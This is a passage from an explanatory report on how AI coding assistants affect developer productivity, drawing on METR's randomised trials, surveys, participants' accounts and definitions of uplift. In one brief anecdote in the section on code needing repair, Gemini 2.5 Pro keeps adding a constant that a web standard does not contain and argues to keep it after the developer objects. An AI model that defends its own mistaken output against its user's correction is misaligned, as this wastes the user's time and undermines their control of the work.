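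METR also asked one of the value questions about other years. The median answer was 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026, and respondents expected 2.5x for March 2027. At about the time of the first date, the developers in the trial believed they were taking 20% less time, which means working 1.25 times as fast. The 1.3x is close to that belief but far from what the trial measured. The survey covered different people doing different work, so their memory of 2025 may be accurate, but the two groups could also agree and both be wrong.

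To catch careless answers, METR checked whether each person's answers were consistent. One question asked how many months it would have taken to deliver last month's work without AI. Another asked how many copies of the respondent, all without AI, the team would have to hire as a replacement. Anyone who answered "two months" and "twenty copies" got penalty points, as did anyone who claimed more experience with AI agents than with AI tools in general. METR removed 10 of the 359 respondents for having too many points. Among the rest, the different measures of value were moderately correlated. This is good evidence that people were not answering at random, but poor evidence that they were right, because people who consistently overestimate AI's value would also give consistent answers.

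METR looked more closely at seven people who had reported, on at least two questions, that the value of their work had changed by 10x or more. It could see public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Two more described things that METR doubted AI agents could do. One seemed to have agents producing an impressive amount, though METR thought this was more a gain in speed or quantity than in value. The last two had given too little detail to judge. METR admits that the researchers' own biases could easily affect such a review. It also picked these seven for their extreme answers, which were the most likely to be badly exaggerated, so their errors are no reason to distrust somebody who answered 1.5x.

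METR's own employees reported smaller gains in value than any other group, and METR offers four possible reasons. Knowing about the 2025 gap may have made their estimates more accurate, or it may have led them to overcorrect. They may also do different kinds of work, or be less free to switch to the tasks where AI helps most. METR leans weakly towards the first explanation but can't settle the question from the survey. If either of the first two is right, reading a study changed what people reported about their own work, as one would expect if such estimates come partly from theory.

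For future surveys, METR recommends asking managers or productivity researchers about the people at their company. A manager who can compare several teams has more evidence than one engineer, but she hasn't seen the same team do the same month's work without AI either.

Some developers who like an AI tool report that it saves them little time. *Beyond the Commit* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,989 developers at the bank BNY Mellon about GitHub Copilot. Although 86% were satisfied with it, around 60% reported saving less than an hour a week. Satisfaction and reported time savings had a correlation of only 0.34, and over a hundred developers reported saving more than two hours a week while being neutral or dissatisfied. This suggests that developers were not just basing their time estimates on how much they liked the tool. However, the survey could not have identified very large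 gains, because the highest option was "2+ hours per week", and two hours is about 5% of a normal working week.

### Checking reports against other measures

One alternative is to work from records of what people did. In February 2026, METR published a study of 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of its technical staff had produced in a month. A language model read a shortened version of each transcript and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to do the successful parts without AI. METR measured the time with AI by counting the ten-minute windows in which the person had typed at least one message. Dividing the first figure by the second gave time savings of about 1.5x to 13x, depending on the person.

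METR treats these figures as a soft upper bound on how much more productive the staff had become. The transcripts cover only the tasks people chose to give to Claude Code. Someone who spends four hours coding at 4x and four hours in meetings does twenty hours' worth of work in eight, a 2.5x speedup overall. People also use AI for things they would otherwise have skipped, and for one staff member these made up about 47% of the estimated time in a sample of eight pieces of work. The model also tended to overestimate how long tasks would take by hand. It often counted a task as successful when the user had just left, and it based its estimates on a general engineer when the actual user was a specialist.

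This method still relies partly on self-report. METR checked the language model's estimates against 34 human estimates of how long the work would have taken without AI, which are also guesses. The model's estimates were usually higher. METR also asked several staff members, over a few days, how many times faster Claude Code had made them, and all their answers were lower than the transcript method's best estimate. They may have been more cautious than other users, though, because they worked for the organisation that had found the 2025 gap.

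In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026) systematically reviewed 45 papers on AI coding assistants. To compare people's perceptions with objective measures such as logged time, they recorded the direction of each finding in the 27 papers that set out to study productivity, and which kind of evidence it came from.

| Type of measure | Findings | Positive | Neutral | Negative | Mixed |
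|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived | 90 | 71.1% | 16.7% | 6.7% | 5.6% |
| Objective | 77 | 54.5% | 29.9% | 14.3% | 1.3% |

Perceptions were positive more often than objective findings, but most of the objective findings were positive too, so the review gives little support to the idea that users' gains are entirely imagined. It also counts a 2% gain the same as a 50% gain, so it can't show how much people exaggerate. The difference between perceptions and objective findings was statistically significant (p < 0.05), but Wittig and colleagues call the test exploratory because many of the findings came from the same papers.

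Some of the difference may come from how researchers word their questions. If a developer disagrees with the statement "My productivity is improved using the AI tool", she may mean that it made no difference or that it slowed her down, and the researchers can't tell which. Objective measures have problems too. *Evolving with AI* (2026) compared developers' survey answers with logs from their code editors. In the survey, 82.3% of respondents reported higher productivity, and the logs showed that AI users typed more code than non-users. These results are consistent, but developers who type more code don't necessarily finish sooner.

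### What reports are good for

People are much better at reporting particular events than averages. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could recognise babies with life-threatening infections before the blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses could not explain how, but when researchers took them through specific incidents, they described a range of warning signs. Some were new to the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults. The researchers confirmed the signs with nurses at another hospital and built a training programme around them.

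The same approach suits developers. A developer asked how much faster she is with AI is likely to offer a theory. If she is asked what happened the last time she threw away the AI's code, she can answer from memory, and somebody can often check her answer against the project's history. People can also describe obstacles and changes of habit that no experimenter thought to measure. One developer at BNY Mellon, whose projects involved upgrading 30 to 40 software libraries, told Chen and colleagues about no longer visiting Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. The interviews also raised the question of whether developers who rely on AI keep building expertise and still feel that the work is theirs, which a trial that times two-hour tasks would not show.

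Some developers stayed out of METR's second experiment because they didn't want to work without AI. Their refusals are informative because they gave up real pay. One participant compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. The median respondent to METR's survey said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month, but that choice was hypothetical, and METR considers the figure weak evidence. The refusals can't be converted into a percentage, since they may have more to do with comfort than speed, and the second experiment's lower pay made it easier to say no. But they helped METR work out in which direction its estimate was probably wrong.

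Some participants also reported that they had started taking on tasks that suited AI agents, or that the quality of their finished code depended on whether they were allowed to use AI. The logged minutes could not have shown either change, and both affect how to interpret a difference in minutes.

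## What have participants' own explanations added to the trials?

Several developers who took part in the 2025 trial later explained publicly why they thought AI had slowed people down, or why it had helped them. Such explanations are easier to check than a claim to be twice as fast, because they imply where the slowdown should be bigger. If AI wastes time by breaking a project's conventions, for instance, it should slow developers more on an old project with strict rules than on a new one.

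Becker and colleagues had already drawn up a list of 21 possible causes. They looked for evidence on each in surveys, interviews, the developers' notes and 143 hours of screen recordings, and judged that five had probably contributed to the slowdown:

- Developers were too optimistic about AI, which may have led them to overuse it.
- They knew their projects very well, so they had less to gain from help.
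- The projects were large and complex, and AI did worse on them.
- Much of the AI's code was not good enough to keep.
- The AI lacked the unwritten knowledge that maintainers build up over years.

Becker and colleagues found evidence against six other causes, including unfamiliar software. Developers who used much the same editor with and without AI were still 24% slower with it. For the remaining ten causes, the evidence was mixed or missing. They warn against relying on the result for any single cause, because the trial was too small to test so many separately. The interviews weren't fully independent of the list of causes, because the researchers often asked pointed questions to follow up their own hunches.

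### Code that needs repair

Domenic Denicola maintains jsdom, a project of just over a million lines that reproduces much of a web browser in JavaScript. He did 19 tasks for the trial over about a month of weekends, with AI allowed on nine of the tasks. By his account, he lost time getting the AI's code to fit the project. When he asked for tests, the agent ignored the conventions in neighbouring files, added pointless comments and made up new things to test instead of reproducing the bug a user had reported. He improved his instructions until the agent produced three or four good tests in a row, but then it would go wrong in some bizarre way and he would have to restart the session.

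The models also relied on outdated or mistaken ideas of how web standards work. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept adding a numbered constant that the relevant standard doesn't contain, apparently because older parts of the standard have constants like it. When Denicola objected to the constant, the model produced polite arguments for keeping it.

Other developers appear to have had the same trouble, since they threw away a lot of AI code and spent noticeable time fixing the rest. They accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions. All of them reported having to modify AI code, and 56% said that it often needed major changes. One said that the AI behaved like a new contributor to the project. Another explained that it lacked the background to recognize that a strange-looking line had to stay for older code to keep working.

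Denicola's explanation also implies that AI should slow developers down more on work they know well. In the second half of the trial, developers rated their experience with each type of task from 1 to 5, and how much they would need to look up from 1 to 3. The slowdown was larger on tasks where they had more experience and needed to look up less. They gave the ratings before the coin toss, so a bad session with AI couldn't have influenced them. Becker and colleagues call this moderate evidence because it comes from only part of the data.

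Repair work is unlikely to explain the whole slowdown, though. In the usable recordings of AI-allowed tasks, reviewing and cleaning up AI output took about 9% of the time, and waiting for it took another 4%. If a job takes 60 minutes without AI and 71 with it, those activities account for only about nine of the 11 extra minutes. AI presumably also saved some typing and searching, which would make the unexplained time longer. That time must have gone on other things, such as writing prompts or sitting idle.

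Denicola avoided reading too much into his own worst tasks. With AI, making the tests run faster took him 4 hours 7 minutes instead of the 30 minutes he had forecast, and writing a batch of new tests took 4 hours 20 minutes instead of an hour. He wondered whether random assignment had given him two hard tasks that would have taken even longer without AI. But he had misjudged tasks in both groups and in both directions, including a bug fix without AI that took 6 minutes instead of 20, and he decided to trust the average over many tasks.

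He also noticed that the screen recorder made him concentrate, and that on no-AI tasks he sat down and coded without distractions. If other participants did the same, the trial compared work with AI to unusually focused work without it. Developers did finish their no-AI tasks slightly faster than they had forecast, which fits this explanation. But the recorder also ran during AI-allowed tasks, and the forecasts may have been cautious.

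### The fastest participant

Quentin Anthony, who worked on GPT-NeoX, a code library for training language models, had the best result of the sixteen participants. The Decoder's *AI coding can make developers slower even if they feel faster* (2025) reported that he took 38% less time with AI. In an interview for Engineering Enablement's *Unpacking METR findings*, he attributed this to choosing suitable tasks. He explained that AI can write documentation or simple tests in seconds, and people enjoy this so much that they start trying AI on work it can't do. After half an hour of failed prompts, they may spend another half hour prompting because they find it hard to accept the loss and start again by hand. Anthony gives the AI about ten minutes and then writes the code himself. He also opens a new chat when a long one fills up with irrelevant material and the model starts repeating itself.

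On this account, people who try to use AI for everything should lose the most time. Developers who experimented with AI or used it as much as possible did slow down more, but the difference was too uncertain to be much evidence. A better test would measure how long each developer kept going with a failing attempt.

Anthony's own result supports his advice less than it appears to. The trial's overall estimate came from sixteen developers, so an estimate for one developer with an average number of tasks is roughly four times as uncertain. A developer for whom AI made no difference could easily appear to take anywhere from 46% less time to 86% more. If AI had slowed all sixteen developers by 19%, four or five of them would still be expected to look faster with AI by chance, and the largest apparent saving would be around 30%. In the trial, four looked faster, and the largest apparent saving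 was 38%.

This calculation is rough because it assumes everyone did the same number of tasks, and it doesn't show that Anthony was merely lucky. Real differences between developers are likely, but sixteen small samples can't reliably show who benefited. Another participant asked the researchers for individual figures and got an interval from 40% less time to 200% more.

Anthony's feeling of being faster doesn't set him apart either, since developers who had lost time felt much the same way. He had praised AI in all his interviews with the researchers and was shocked to learn that it had slowed developers down on average. His description of how people get stuck is useful because researchers can look for that behavior in recordings, whether or not he was really 38% faster.

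### Tasks the developers held back

A participant who worked on the code of the discussion site LessWrong admitted to leaving some tasks out of the 2025 trial. Some seemed too important or daunting to risk having to do without AI. Others were large, open-ended new projects that were hard to write up as neat tasks, and the developer thought AI might have helped more with those.

If many participants withheld tasks in this way, the trial made AI look worse than it was. Its data can't show whether they did, because the withheld tasks were never part of the trial. The included tasks were smaller than usual, partly because Becker and colleagues had asked developers to split up big ones. The researchers weren't sure whether this would help or hurt AI's result, since small, well-defined tasks are easier for AI but also for an expert working alone.

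Many developers held tasks back from METR's second trial, but that doesn't prove that developers often did so in early 2025, when the tools were weaker and people had less reason to avoid working without them. Still, the participant had spotted a real problem that nobody could have found by reanalysing the logged times.

The same developer said that, while a prompt was running, they would often open social media and stay there long after the AI had finished. They said they did this much less during the trial because they were being more conscientious, which would make AI look better in the trial than in ordinary work. The recordings still showed somewhat more idle time on AI-allowed tasks, so the habit may have continued to a lesser extent.

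### The learning-curve dispute

Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, took no part in the trial but thought METR had misread it. He argued that using Cursor well is a different skill from asking a chatbot questions and takes a long time to learn. Only one of the sixteen developers seemed to have used Cursor for more than about a week of working time, and that developer was faster with AI. Shear thought the trial showed that people are slow while they learn a new tool, and revealed almost nothing about experienced users. Willison had a similar theory.

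David Rein, one of the trial's researchers, replied that the developers had plenty of experience with language models. Seven had used them for hundreds of hours, seven for 10 to 100 hours, and two for less than 10. The two sides disagreed about how well experience with a chatbot prepares someone to use Cursor, though neither disputed the figures.

If Shear is right, developers who had used Cursor before the trial should have done better than beginners, and everyone should have improved with practice. But developers with earlier Cursor experience were slowed down about as much as the rest. Becker and colleagues also grouped the tasks by how many hours the developer had spent with Cursor by then, including time before the trial, and saw no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours. This is the best evidence against Shear, but each group had so few tasks that a moderate improvement could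 have gone unnoticed.

Fourteen of the sixteen developers rated themselves average or better as Cursor users at the end of the study. These ratings are weak evidence of skill, because the same people had just misjudged whether AI was saving them time. METR's researchers watched the recordings and thought the developers used Cursor about as well as the researchers themselves did. This rules out gross incompetence, but the researchers may not have been experts either.

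METR told the economists and machine-learning experts who forecast the trial's result that only 25% of the developers had used Cursor, when the true figure was 44%. They still expected AI to cut completion times by nearly 40%. They evidently didn't see inexperience as a reason to expect a slowdown, so the learning-curve explanation became popular only once people knew the result. That is a reason to be wary of the explanation, but it could still be true, since the forecasters were badly wrong about the trial and may also have been wrong about how long Cursor takes to learn.

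A skill that people pick up quickly should have produced visible gains within the first few dozen hours, so Shear's explanation fits only if developers improve very little for about fifty hours and then start to benefit. This could happen if the gains come from changing how they work. Denicola, for example, wrote no standing instructions to teach the AI his project's conventions, because he doubted it was worth the effort for nine tasks. The LessWrong developer hadn't written any either, and blamed laziness. Someone could use Cursor for fifty hours without writing such instructions, then get much better results in the week they wrote them.

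The Pragmatic Engineer's *Cursor makes developers less effective?* identified Anthony as the experienced Cursor user whose speed-up seemed to support Shear until a second developer's corrected hours cancelled it out. This identification is uncertain because the paper doesn't name the developer and originally estimated that developer's saving at about 25%, not 38%. Anthony's own explanation was also more about habits and choice of task than hours of practice.

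Denicola had hardly used coding agents before the trial because Google, his employer, banned most outside tools. But he found agent mode easy to learn and doubted that inexperience explained much of the slowdown. He deserves some credit for rejecting an explanation that would have flattered him, though a beginner can't easily tell what an expert would do differently. He also thought he could have got more out of the tools by putting more time into them at the start, which is close to Shear's point.

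So a lack of basic skills seems unlikely to explain the slowdown, though the trial doesn't rule out gains after several hundred hours of practice.

### The second trial

*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, February 2026) reports on the trial that METR began in August 2025. The trial again randomised individual tasks, more than 800 in total, from 57 developers on 143 projects. METR recruited the 47 new developers from a wider range of projects, some smaller and newer.

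| Group | Change in completion time | 95% interval | Equivalent speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84x |
| Second trial, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22x |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04x |

The signs are easy to get wrong. METR's report calls the result for the returning developers "a speedup of -18%", which taken literally would be a slowdown. The minus sign means that tasks took less time. *METR’s developer productivity research* (2026), a blog post, corrected people who were claiming that METR had found an 18% productivity boost. That figure covers only the ten returning developers, and METR itself didn't trust the data. (Even if it were exactly right, taking 18% less time would mean getting 22% more done per hour.)

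The change from +19% to −18% doesn't settle the learning-curve dispute. The returning developers had had months to practise, but the tools had also improved, and the ten who came back may not have been typical of the original sixteen. The results also don't fit neatly with explanations based on how well developers know their projects. Some of the new developers' projects were smaller and newer, so if AI helps least on big, mature projects, the new developers should have gained more than the returning ones. The estimates suggest they gained less, although the intervals overlap so much that this could easily be chance.

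### How the developers changed the reading of it

Based mostly on what developers said about their choices, METR (2026) concluded that its estimates of the time AI tools saved in late 2025 were probably too low. The logged times alone might suggest that the tools saved new participants almost no time.

The refusals and withheld tasks make the measured saving too small only if people actually save more time where they expect to. A developer knows that she kept a task out of the trial, but she is estimating when she says AI would have finished it in a tenth of the time. Developers in the first trial were badly wrong in their estimates of time saved.

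Working with several agents at once caused a different problem, because developers could count their time in more than one way. Suppose a developer spends 5 minutes instructing an agent, works on something else for 40 minutes while it runs, and then spends 10 minutes checking the result. She could log 15 minutes or 55. If she logs 55, the trial counts her other work as time spent on the AI task, and AI looks too slow. If she logs 15, she leaves out any time she lost by switching between tasks, and AI may look too fast. METR didn't say which was more common, so it's unclear which way this pushed the estimate.

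Developers also reported differences in the quality of their finished work, which could bias the result either way. The logged minutes leave out some of AI's benefit if developers wrote more tests with it, and make AI look better than it was if they accepted worse code.

The pay cut makes the refusals harder to interpret. A developer who turned down twenty hours of work gave up $3,000 at the first trial's rate of $150 an hour, but $1,000 at the second trial's rate of $50. More people might have refused at the lower rate even if they valued AI as much as before. METR's interviews and surveys suggested that higher expectations of AI were the main reason, but METR cut the pay while the tools were improving, so it can't say how much each contributed.

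Lower pay may have contributed to the refusals, which would make them weaker evidence of how attached developers have become to AI. It matters less for the direction of the bias, because developers who most dislike working without AI would probably still be among the first to refuse. But lower pay may also have deterred busy or highly paid developers for reasons unrelated to AI, and nobody knows whether AI would have helped them more or less than average.

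Because of selection bias, METR called its estimate a likely lower bound on how much AI helped these developers. But the estimate is also subject to chance, and the intervals show that the true saving for the developers and tasks in the trial could still be smaller.

### How much could selection hide?

A pseudonymous blogger, TFD, used METR's published data to estimate how large the hidden effect might be. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated that tasks in the whole sample took 6% less time with AI. The estimated reduction was 12% for tasks on which developers had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 5% for the others.

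This supports METR's assumption that people save more time where they expect to. Rein had noticed a similar tendency in the first trial: developers were wrong about the average but had some idea of which tasks AI would help with most. The evidence is limited, though. TFD chose the one-hour cutoff after trying others, partly because it produced a bigger difference, and reported no measure of uncertainty. The cutoff also picks out long tasks, since AI can't save an hour on a forty-minute job, so the difference may simply reflect AI helping more with longer work.

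TFD also estimated the effect for each developer, using a model that treats individual differences as variation around a shared average. The largest estimated saving was 25%. Such models normally pull extreme results towards the average, so this figure is less affected by luck than Anthony's 38% from the first trial, though luck may still have inflated it because it is the largest of 57 estimates.

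To see what selection might be hiding, TFD imagined that half the tasks and half the developers were missing, and that the missing ones resembled the best cases in the data. The calculation goes roughly like this:

1. The missing tasks save 7 percentage points more than the observed ones, which is the difference between 12% and 5%. Averaging 6% and 13% gives 9.5%.
2. The missing developers all match the best one, at 25%. Adjusting for their missing tasks in the same way gives 28.5%.
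3. Averaging 9.5% and 28.5% gives about 19%. TFD's own result is 20%.

TFD deliberately leaned towards large effects and didn't offer 20% as a best guess. The calculation shows that accounting for fairly strong selection could raise the estimated saving from 6% to 20% if the missing cases were like the best observed ones. But the missing cases could be better than anything in the data. The developer who avoided submitting jobs that would take two hours with AI and twenty without was describing a 90% saving. If the missing half of the work took 60% less time with AI and the observed half took 6% less, the overall saving would be 33%. The data can't rule this out, because it contains nothing about the missing tasks.

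TFD's estimates make some claims harder to believe. "Three times as fast" implies a 67% saving. To get there from 6%, nearly all of these developers' work would have to be missing from the trial, or they would have to do the missing part almost instantly with AI. METR thought the selection affected a minority of developers and tasks, but that the most active users of AI were probably among the missing, so some of them may have gained far more than the average.

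### Comparing two models instead

METR considered several ways to repair the design. Shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay might persuade people to do their no-AI tasks. Assigning each developer to use AI for all tasks or none would stop them from choosing tasks based on whether they might have to do them without AI. But someone who already refuses to do half their work without AI would be very unlikely to agree to do all of it that way, and differences between developers would make the result less precise. Another option was to give everyone the same task, some with AI and some without.

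METR's November 2026 pilot took the last approach but replaced the group without AI with one that used an older model. Participants had to speed up a script for fine-tuning, which means training an existing AI model further on new examples. They worked 1.8 times as fast with Fable 5 as with Opus 4.6 (4.4 hours of active work against eight), a 45% reduction in completion time.

This design removes several of the problems that participants had described. They can't hold back tasks that suit AI, because they don't choose the task. They have less reason to refuse to take part, because everyone gets a capable assistant. Everyone's result is measured by how fast the script runs, so nobody can appear quicker by settling for a worse script. METR also counted hours of active human work, which leaves out time when an agent ran unattended, although someone still has to decide what counts as active.

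The tradeoff is that the pilot can't show how much faster people work with Fable 5 than without AI. To calculate that, METR would have to multiply the 1.8x by the speed-up from using Opus 4.6 instead of no AI on the same task, which the pilot had no group to measure. The total would be 3.6x if Opus 4.6 doubled people's speed, but only 1.8x if it made no difference.

The 1.8x figure also depends on how steadily people made progress. If the Opus 4.6 group reached its final result after five hours and then got stuck, Fable 5 would have reached the same result only about 36 minutes sooner. The figure is most meaningful if the Opus 4.6 group was still improving near the end.

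Speeding up a training script suits an experiment because success is easy to measure, but that also makes the task unusually suitable for AI. An agent can try a change, run the script and see at once whether it got faster. Denicola's trouble was with conventions that no automatic score would have checked. The pilot also doesn't show which tasks people choose when they can use AI, or what work they attempt only because they have it.

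## Can a trial and a user who disagree both be right?

A programmer can be right that AI makes her twice as fast even if an accurate trial of the same tools finds that she gains much less. People change what they work on once they have AI, so the speedup depends on which tasks are compared. In May 2026, METR defined three measures of uplift to distinguish these possibilities. "Old tasks" are what someone would do on a typical day before AI is available. "New tasks" are what the same person would choose to do on a typical day with AI available, including work she still does by hand.

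- Uplift on old tasks is the time the old tasks take without AI, divided by the time they take with it.
- Uplift on new tasks is the same ratio for the new tasks.
- Uplift in value is the value of what she produces in a day with AI, divided by the value of what she produced in a day without it.

Value might mean revenue or the number of papers finished. Where it has no natural unit, *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026), the mathematical companion to METR's note, measures it by how much longer equally valuable work would take without AI.

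### A worked example

METR gives the example of an engineer with an eight-hour day. Before AI, a document or a pull request takes her an hour, and she does four of each. AI halves the time for pull requests but makes no difference to documents. She still spends half her day on each, so she now finishes four documents and eight pull requests.

With AI, her old tasks would take 4 + 2 = 6 hours instead of eight, an uplift of 8/6, or 1.33x. Her new tasks take eight hours and would take 4 + 8 = 12 without AI, an uplift of 1.5x. METR writes these as +33% and +50%. (Here a plus sign is good news, whereas in the trial results it meant slower. As changes in completion time, the same figures are −25% and −33%.)

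Her uplift in value depends on how much the extra pull requests are worth to her. METR supposes that the value of her day is √(documents × pull requests), so a day of nothing but pull requests would be worthless. Splitting her time equally is then the best choice both before and after AI. Her day was worth √(4 × 4) = 4 and is now worth √(4 × 8) ≈ 5.66, which is 1.41 times as much.

In a more extreme version, a pull request takes five hours without AI and one hour with it. She goes from four documents and 0.8 of a pull request a day to four of each. Her old day's work would now take 4.8 hours instead of eight, and her new day's work would take 24 hours without AI.

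| Measure | Pull requests 2x as fast | Pull requests 5x as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift on old tasks | 1.33x (+33%) | 1.67x (+67%) |
| Uplift in value | 1.41x (+41%) | 2.24x (+124%) |
| Uplift on new tasks | 1.5x (+50%) | 3x (+200%) |

In the extreme version, a perfect trial on her old tasks would find that AI cut the time they took by 40%. She would also be right to say that AI makes her three times as fast, if she meant at the work she does now, and she could truthfully report writing five times as many pull requests. But an employer deciding what the tool is worth would want the 2.24x figure.

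The same reasoning shows why code output is a poor guide to research output. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, applies an equivalent formula to someone who spends half their time coding and finds that eight times as much code gives √8, or about 2.8, times as much research.

### Why the measures come in that order

In the first example, the engineer could do 1.33 times as much of everything she used to do in eight hours with AI. She picks a different mix of tasks. If she chooses well, that mix is worth at least as much to her, so her uplift in value is at least 1.33x.

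Before AI, she could have done two thirds of her new mix in eight hours, or about 2.7 documents and 5.3 pull requests. She chose four of each instead, so that must have been worth at least two thirds as much as the new mix. Her uplift in value is therefore at most 1.5x. Both steps assume that doubling the amount of every task doubles the value of the day.

Economists face the same problem when measuring the cost of living, and METR credits the inequalities to a 1924 result by Konüs. If chicken gets cheaper, shoppers may buy more of it and less beef. Pricing last year's groceries at this year's prices misses what they gained by switching. Pricing this year's groceries at last year's prices exaggerates the gain, because they would not have bought so much chicken when it was expensive. In the AI version, hours replace money and tasks replace groceries.

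The most doubtful assumption is that people know where AI helps. They divide their time according to the speed-up they think they get, so if they are wrong, the uplift figures can fall in a different order. Suppose the engineer in the first example believes that AI halves the time for a pull request, when in fact AI raises the time from 60 minutes to 72. She therefore switches to two documents and five pull requests a day, which fills her eight hours. Her uplift is now lower on new tasks (0.88x) than on old tasks (0.91x), and her uplift in value, by the same formula as before, is lower than both at 0.79x.

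METR lists other ways the ranking can fail. Someone may spend time on AI now because she expects the practice to pay off later, or her employer may reward her for something other than valuable work. The boundaries between tasks are also partly arbitrary. The ranking is still a sensible default, but it doesn't guarantee that a particular user's uplift in value exceeds what a trial on her old tasks would suggest.

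### Tasks that people do only because they are cheap

Time saved can greatly overstate the value of AI when people use it for tasks that would otherwise have taken too long to do. *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory* (Cunningham, 2026) illustrates this with an imagined way of turning lead into gold that cuts the price of gold by 99%. Someone who then spends 1% of her income on gold objects buys what would have cost her whole income at the old price. Valued at old prices, her purchases have nearly doubled, but she is hardly twice as well off, since she was content to own no gold before.

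METR calls the equivalent at work a "Cadillac task", after Cunningham's comparison of AI to selling a Cadillac at the price of a Toyota rather than making every car cheaper. One of *Formal Uplift*'s two authors began building personal apps with Claude Code once the model Opus 4.5 could produce a working one from a single request. Building them had previously looked like months of work, and earlier tools had not made it easy enough to be worthwhile. He could claim a huge speed-up, but he had hardly built any such apps before, which suggests that they weren't worth much to him compared with the effort.

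A few hours of work that AI speeds up greatly can dominate someone's estimate of how much it helps. METR gives the example of an academic who uses AI to make a small website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. If making it takes a tenth of her working week and AI doesn't affect the rest, her uplift on new tasks is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9x, even though the website may have added almost nothing to her research.

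Kwa has seen colleagues at METR make a diagram of how all the tasks in a project depend on each other, and redo a project's entire statistical method for one sanity check. Such extras are usually worth something. If someone sensibly spends an hour using an agent to make a diagram that would have taken 25 hours by hand, the diagram should be worth at least an hour of her ordinary work, which is 4% of the value that the time saving suggests. This doesn't hold if she made it because playing with the agent was fun, which Kwa accepts can happen.

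Not everything people do only with AI is a luxury, though. Staff at Anthropic reported that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have happened otherwise, and some of it may have been valuable work that they lacked the skills to do alone. Cunningham suggests finding out which tasks people care about by adding a small obstacle to each one, such as a few minutes of solving CAPTCHAs (the puzzles websites use to keep out bots). If people then drop a task, it can't have been worth much more to them than those few minutes.

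Tasks that AI makes easy can also distort estimates that appear to be about work people did before AI. Tamkin and McCrory (2025) estimated that Claude raises productivity across the economy by roughly 17%. They took the share of work on which people regularly use Claude, about 11%, from a catalogue of jobs that predates AI, and combined it with an 80% time saving estimated from real conversations. METR objects that those conversations include only the requests people chose to bring to Claude. A translator may get a fivefold speed-up on the paragraphs she gives Claude and none on the contracts she still translates herself, so applying the fivefold figure to all her translation exaggerates the gain.

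### Measures for a whole organisation

Companies that build AI want to know how much it speeds up their own research, but "our staff are four times as productive" is at least as ambiguous as one person's claim. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, separates several meanings of such a claim.

- Serial labour acceleration is how much faster everyone would have to work, at everything from drawing to meetings, for the company to be equally productive without AI. If the studio would do as well with no AI and staff who did two hours' work every hour, the figure is 2x.
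- Parallel labour acceleration is how many times larger the company would have to be, with similarly skilled people and no AI. If the studio would need 30 people, the figure is 3x.
- Current work acceleration is how much slower the company would have been at last week's actual work without AI. If the studio made 40 mock-ups in a week and would have needed four weeks to draw them by hand, the figure is 4x, even if the client only wanted five.

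All these figures could be true of the same studio. The parallel figure is normally higher than the serial one because extra people are less useful than extra speed. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* gives the example of a robot factory, which no number of engineers could make twice as productive within ten minutes. Each improvement has to be found, installed and tested before the next round can begin. Faster engineers would shorten every round delayed by human work, while additional engineers would often have to wait for the previous result.

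Current work acceleration measures how much longer a company's current work would take without AI. It is the company-level equivalent of uplift on new tasks, so it also tends to exaggerate the speed-up from AI. Redwood Research's *My picture of the present in AI* (2026) guessed that people at leading AI companies might need 3 to 20 times as long to do their current work without AI, while the serial speed-up in engineering was only about 1.6x.

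The serial measure tracks value more closely but is harder to estimate, because it requires people to imagine a company that doesn't exist. A reader commenting on Redwood Research's blog pointed out that very fast humans would still write less code than people with AI do, since writing code would still be slow compared with their other work. They would do more of something else, and someone would have to judge whether it was equally valuable.

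People may not distinguish between these quantities when they answer surveys. METR asked respondents how many copies of themselves, working without AI, a team would need, which is close to parallel labour acceleration for one person. Because copies have to coordinate, METR expected higher answers to this question than to its question about how long equally valuable work would take, but the answers were not clearly higher.

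### Which quantity trials and users report

A trial measures the speed-up on the tasks it includes. Peng and colleagues had every programmer write the same web server, so they measured Copilot's effect on that job, which may not have been part of anyone's normal work before or after adopting the tool.

The developers in METR's trials chose their own tasks before they knew whether AI would be allowed. Suppose a dashboard would take one hour with AI and 19 without, and a developer would give up three hours of other work to have it. She would build it with AI but not without it. If a coin toss decides whether she can use AI, the dashboard would take her ten hours on average, so she leaves it off her list. If she would give up 12 hours for it, she lists it, even though she wouldn't build it by hand. Her list therefore includes some, but not all, of the work she would do only because of AI. This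 is why METR thinks its trials probably measured something between uplift on old tasks and uplift on new tasks.

The 2025 trial probably measured something close to uplift on old tasks, since METR saw little sign that AI was changing what those developers worked on. In the second trial, some developers told METR that they had moved to work that suits agents, which would push the result towards uplift on new tasks. Many developers withheld tasks, which would probably push the result back towards uplift on old ones.

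Personal reports tend to be about new tasks, because the easiest way to answer "how much faster are you?" is to think of recent work and imagine doing it without AI. METR guesses that respondents to Anthropic's staff surveys do this. Some people probably think only of the tasks they gave to AI, which makes their answer even higher. In the engineer's first example, she would answer 2x, although even her uplift on new tasks is only 1.5x.

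Objective records can have the same bias. Epoch AI had language models estimate how long an experienced engineer would need to write each change to OpenAI's public Codex repository without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, on 8% of the days a core contributor worked on the project, that person's changes would have taken more than 24 hours by these estimates, up from 2% a year earlier. Nobody could do that much in a day without AI, so this is decent evidence of a large uplift on new tasks. Epoch AI treats the estimates as an upper bound on time saved because, without AI, the engineers would have built less or built something different.

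Differences like these could explain much of the gap between a modest trial result and a user's report of a threefold gain. Cunningham and Whitfill think that low-value tasks also help explain why workers report feeling 2 to 10 times as productive while economic growth stays modest.

### An error about the same tasks

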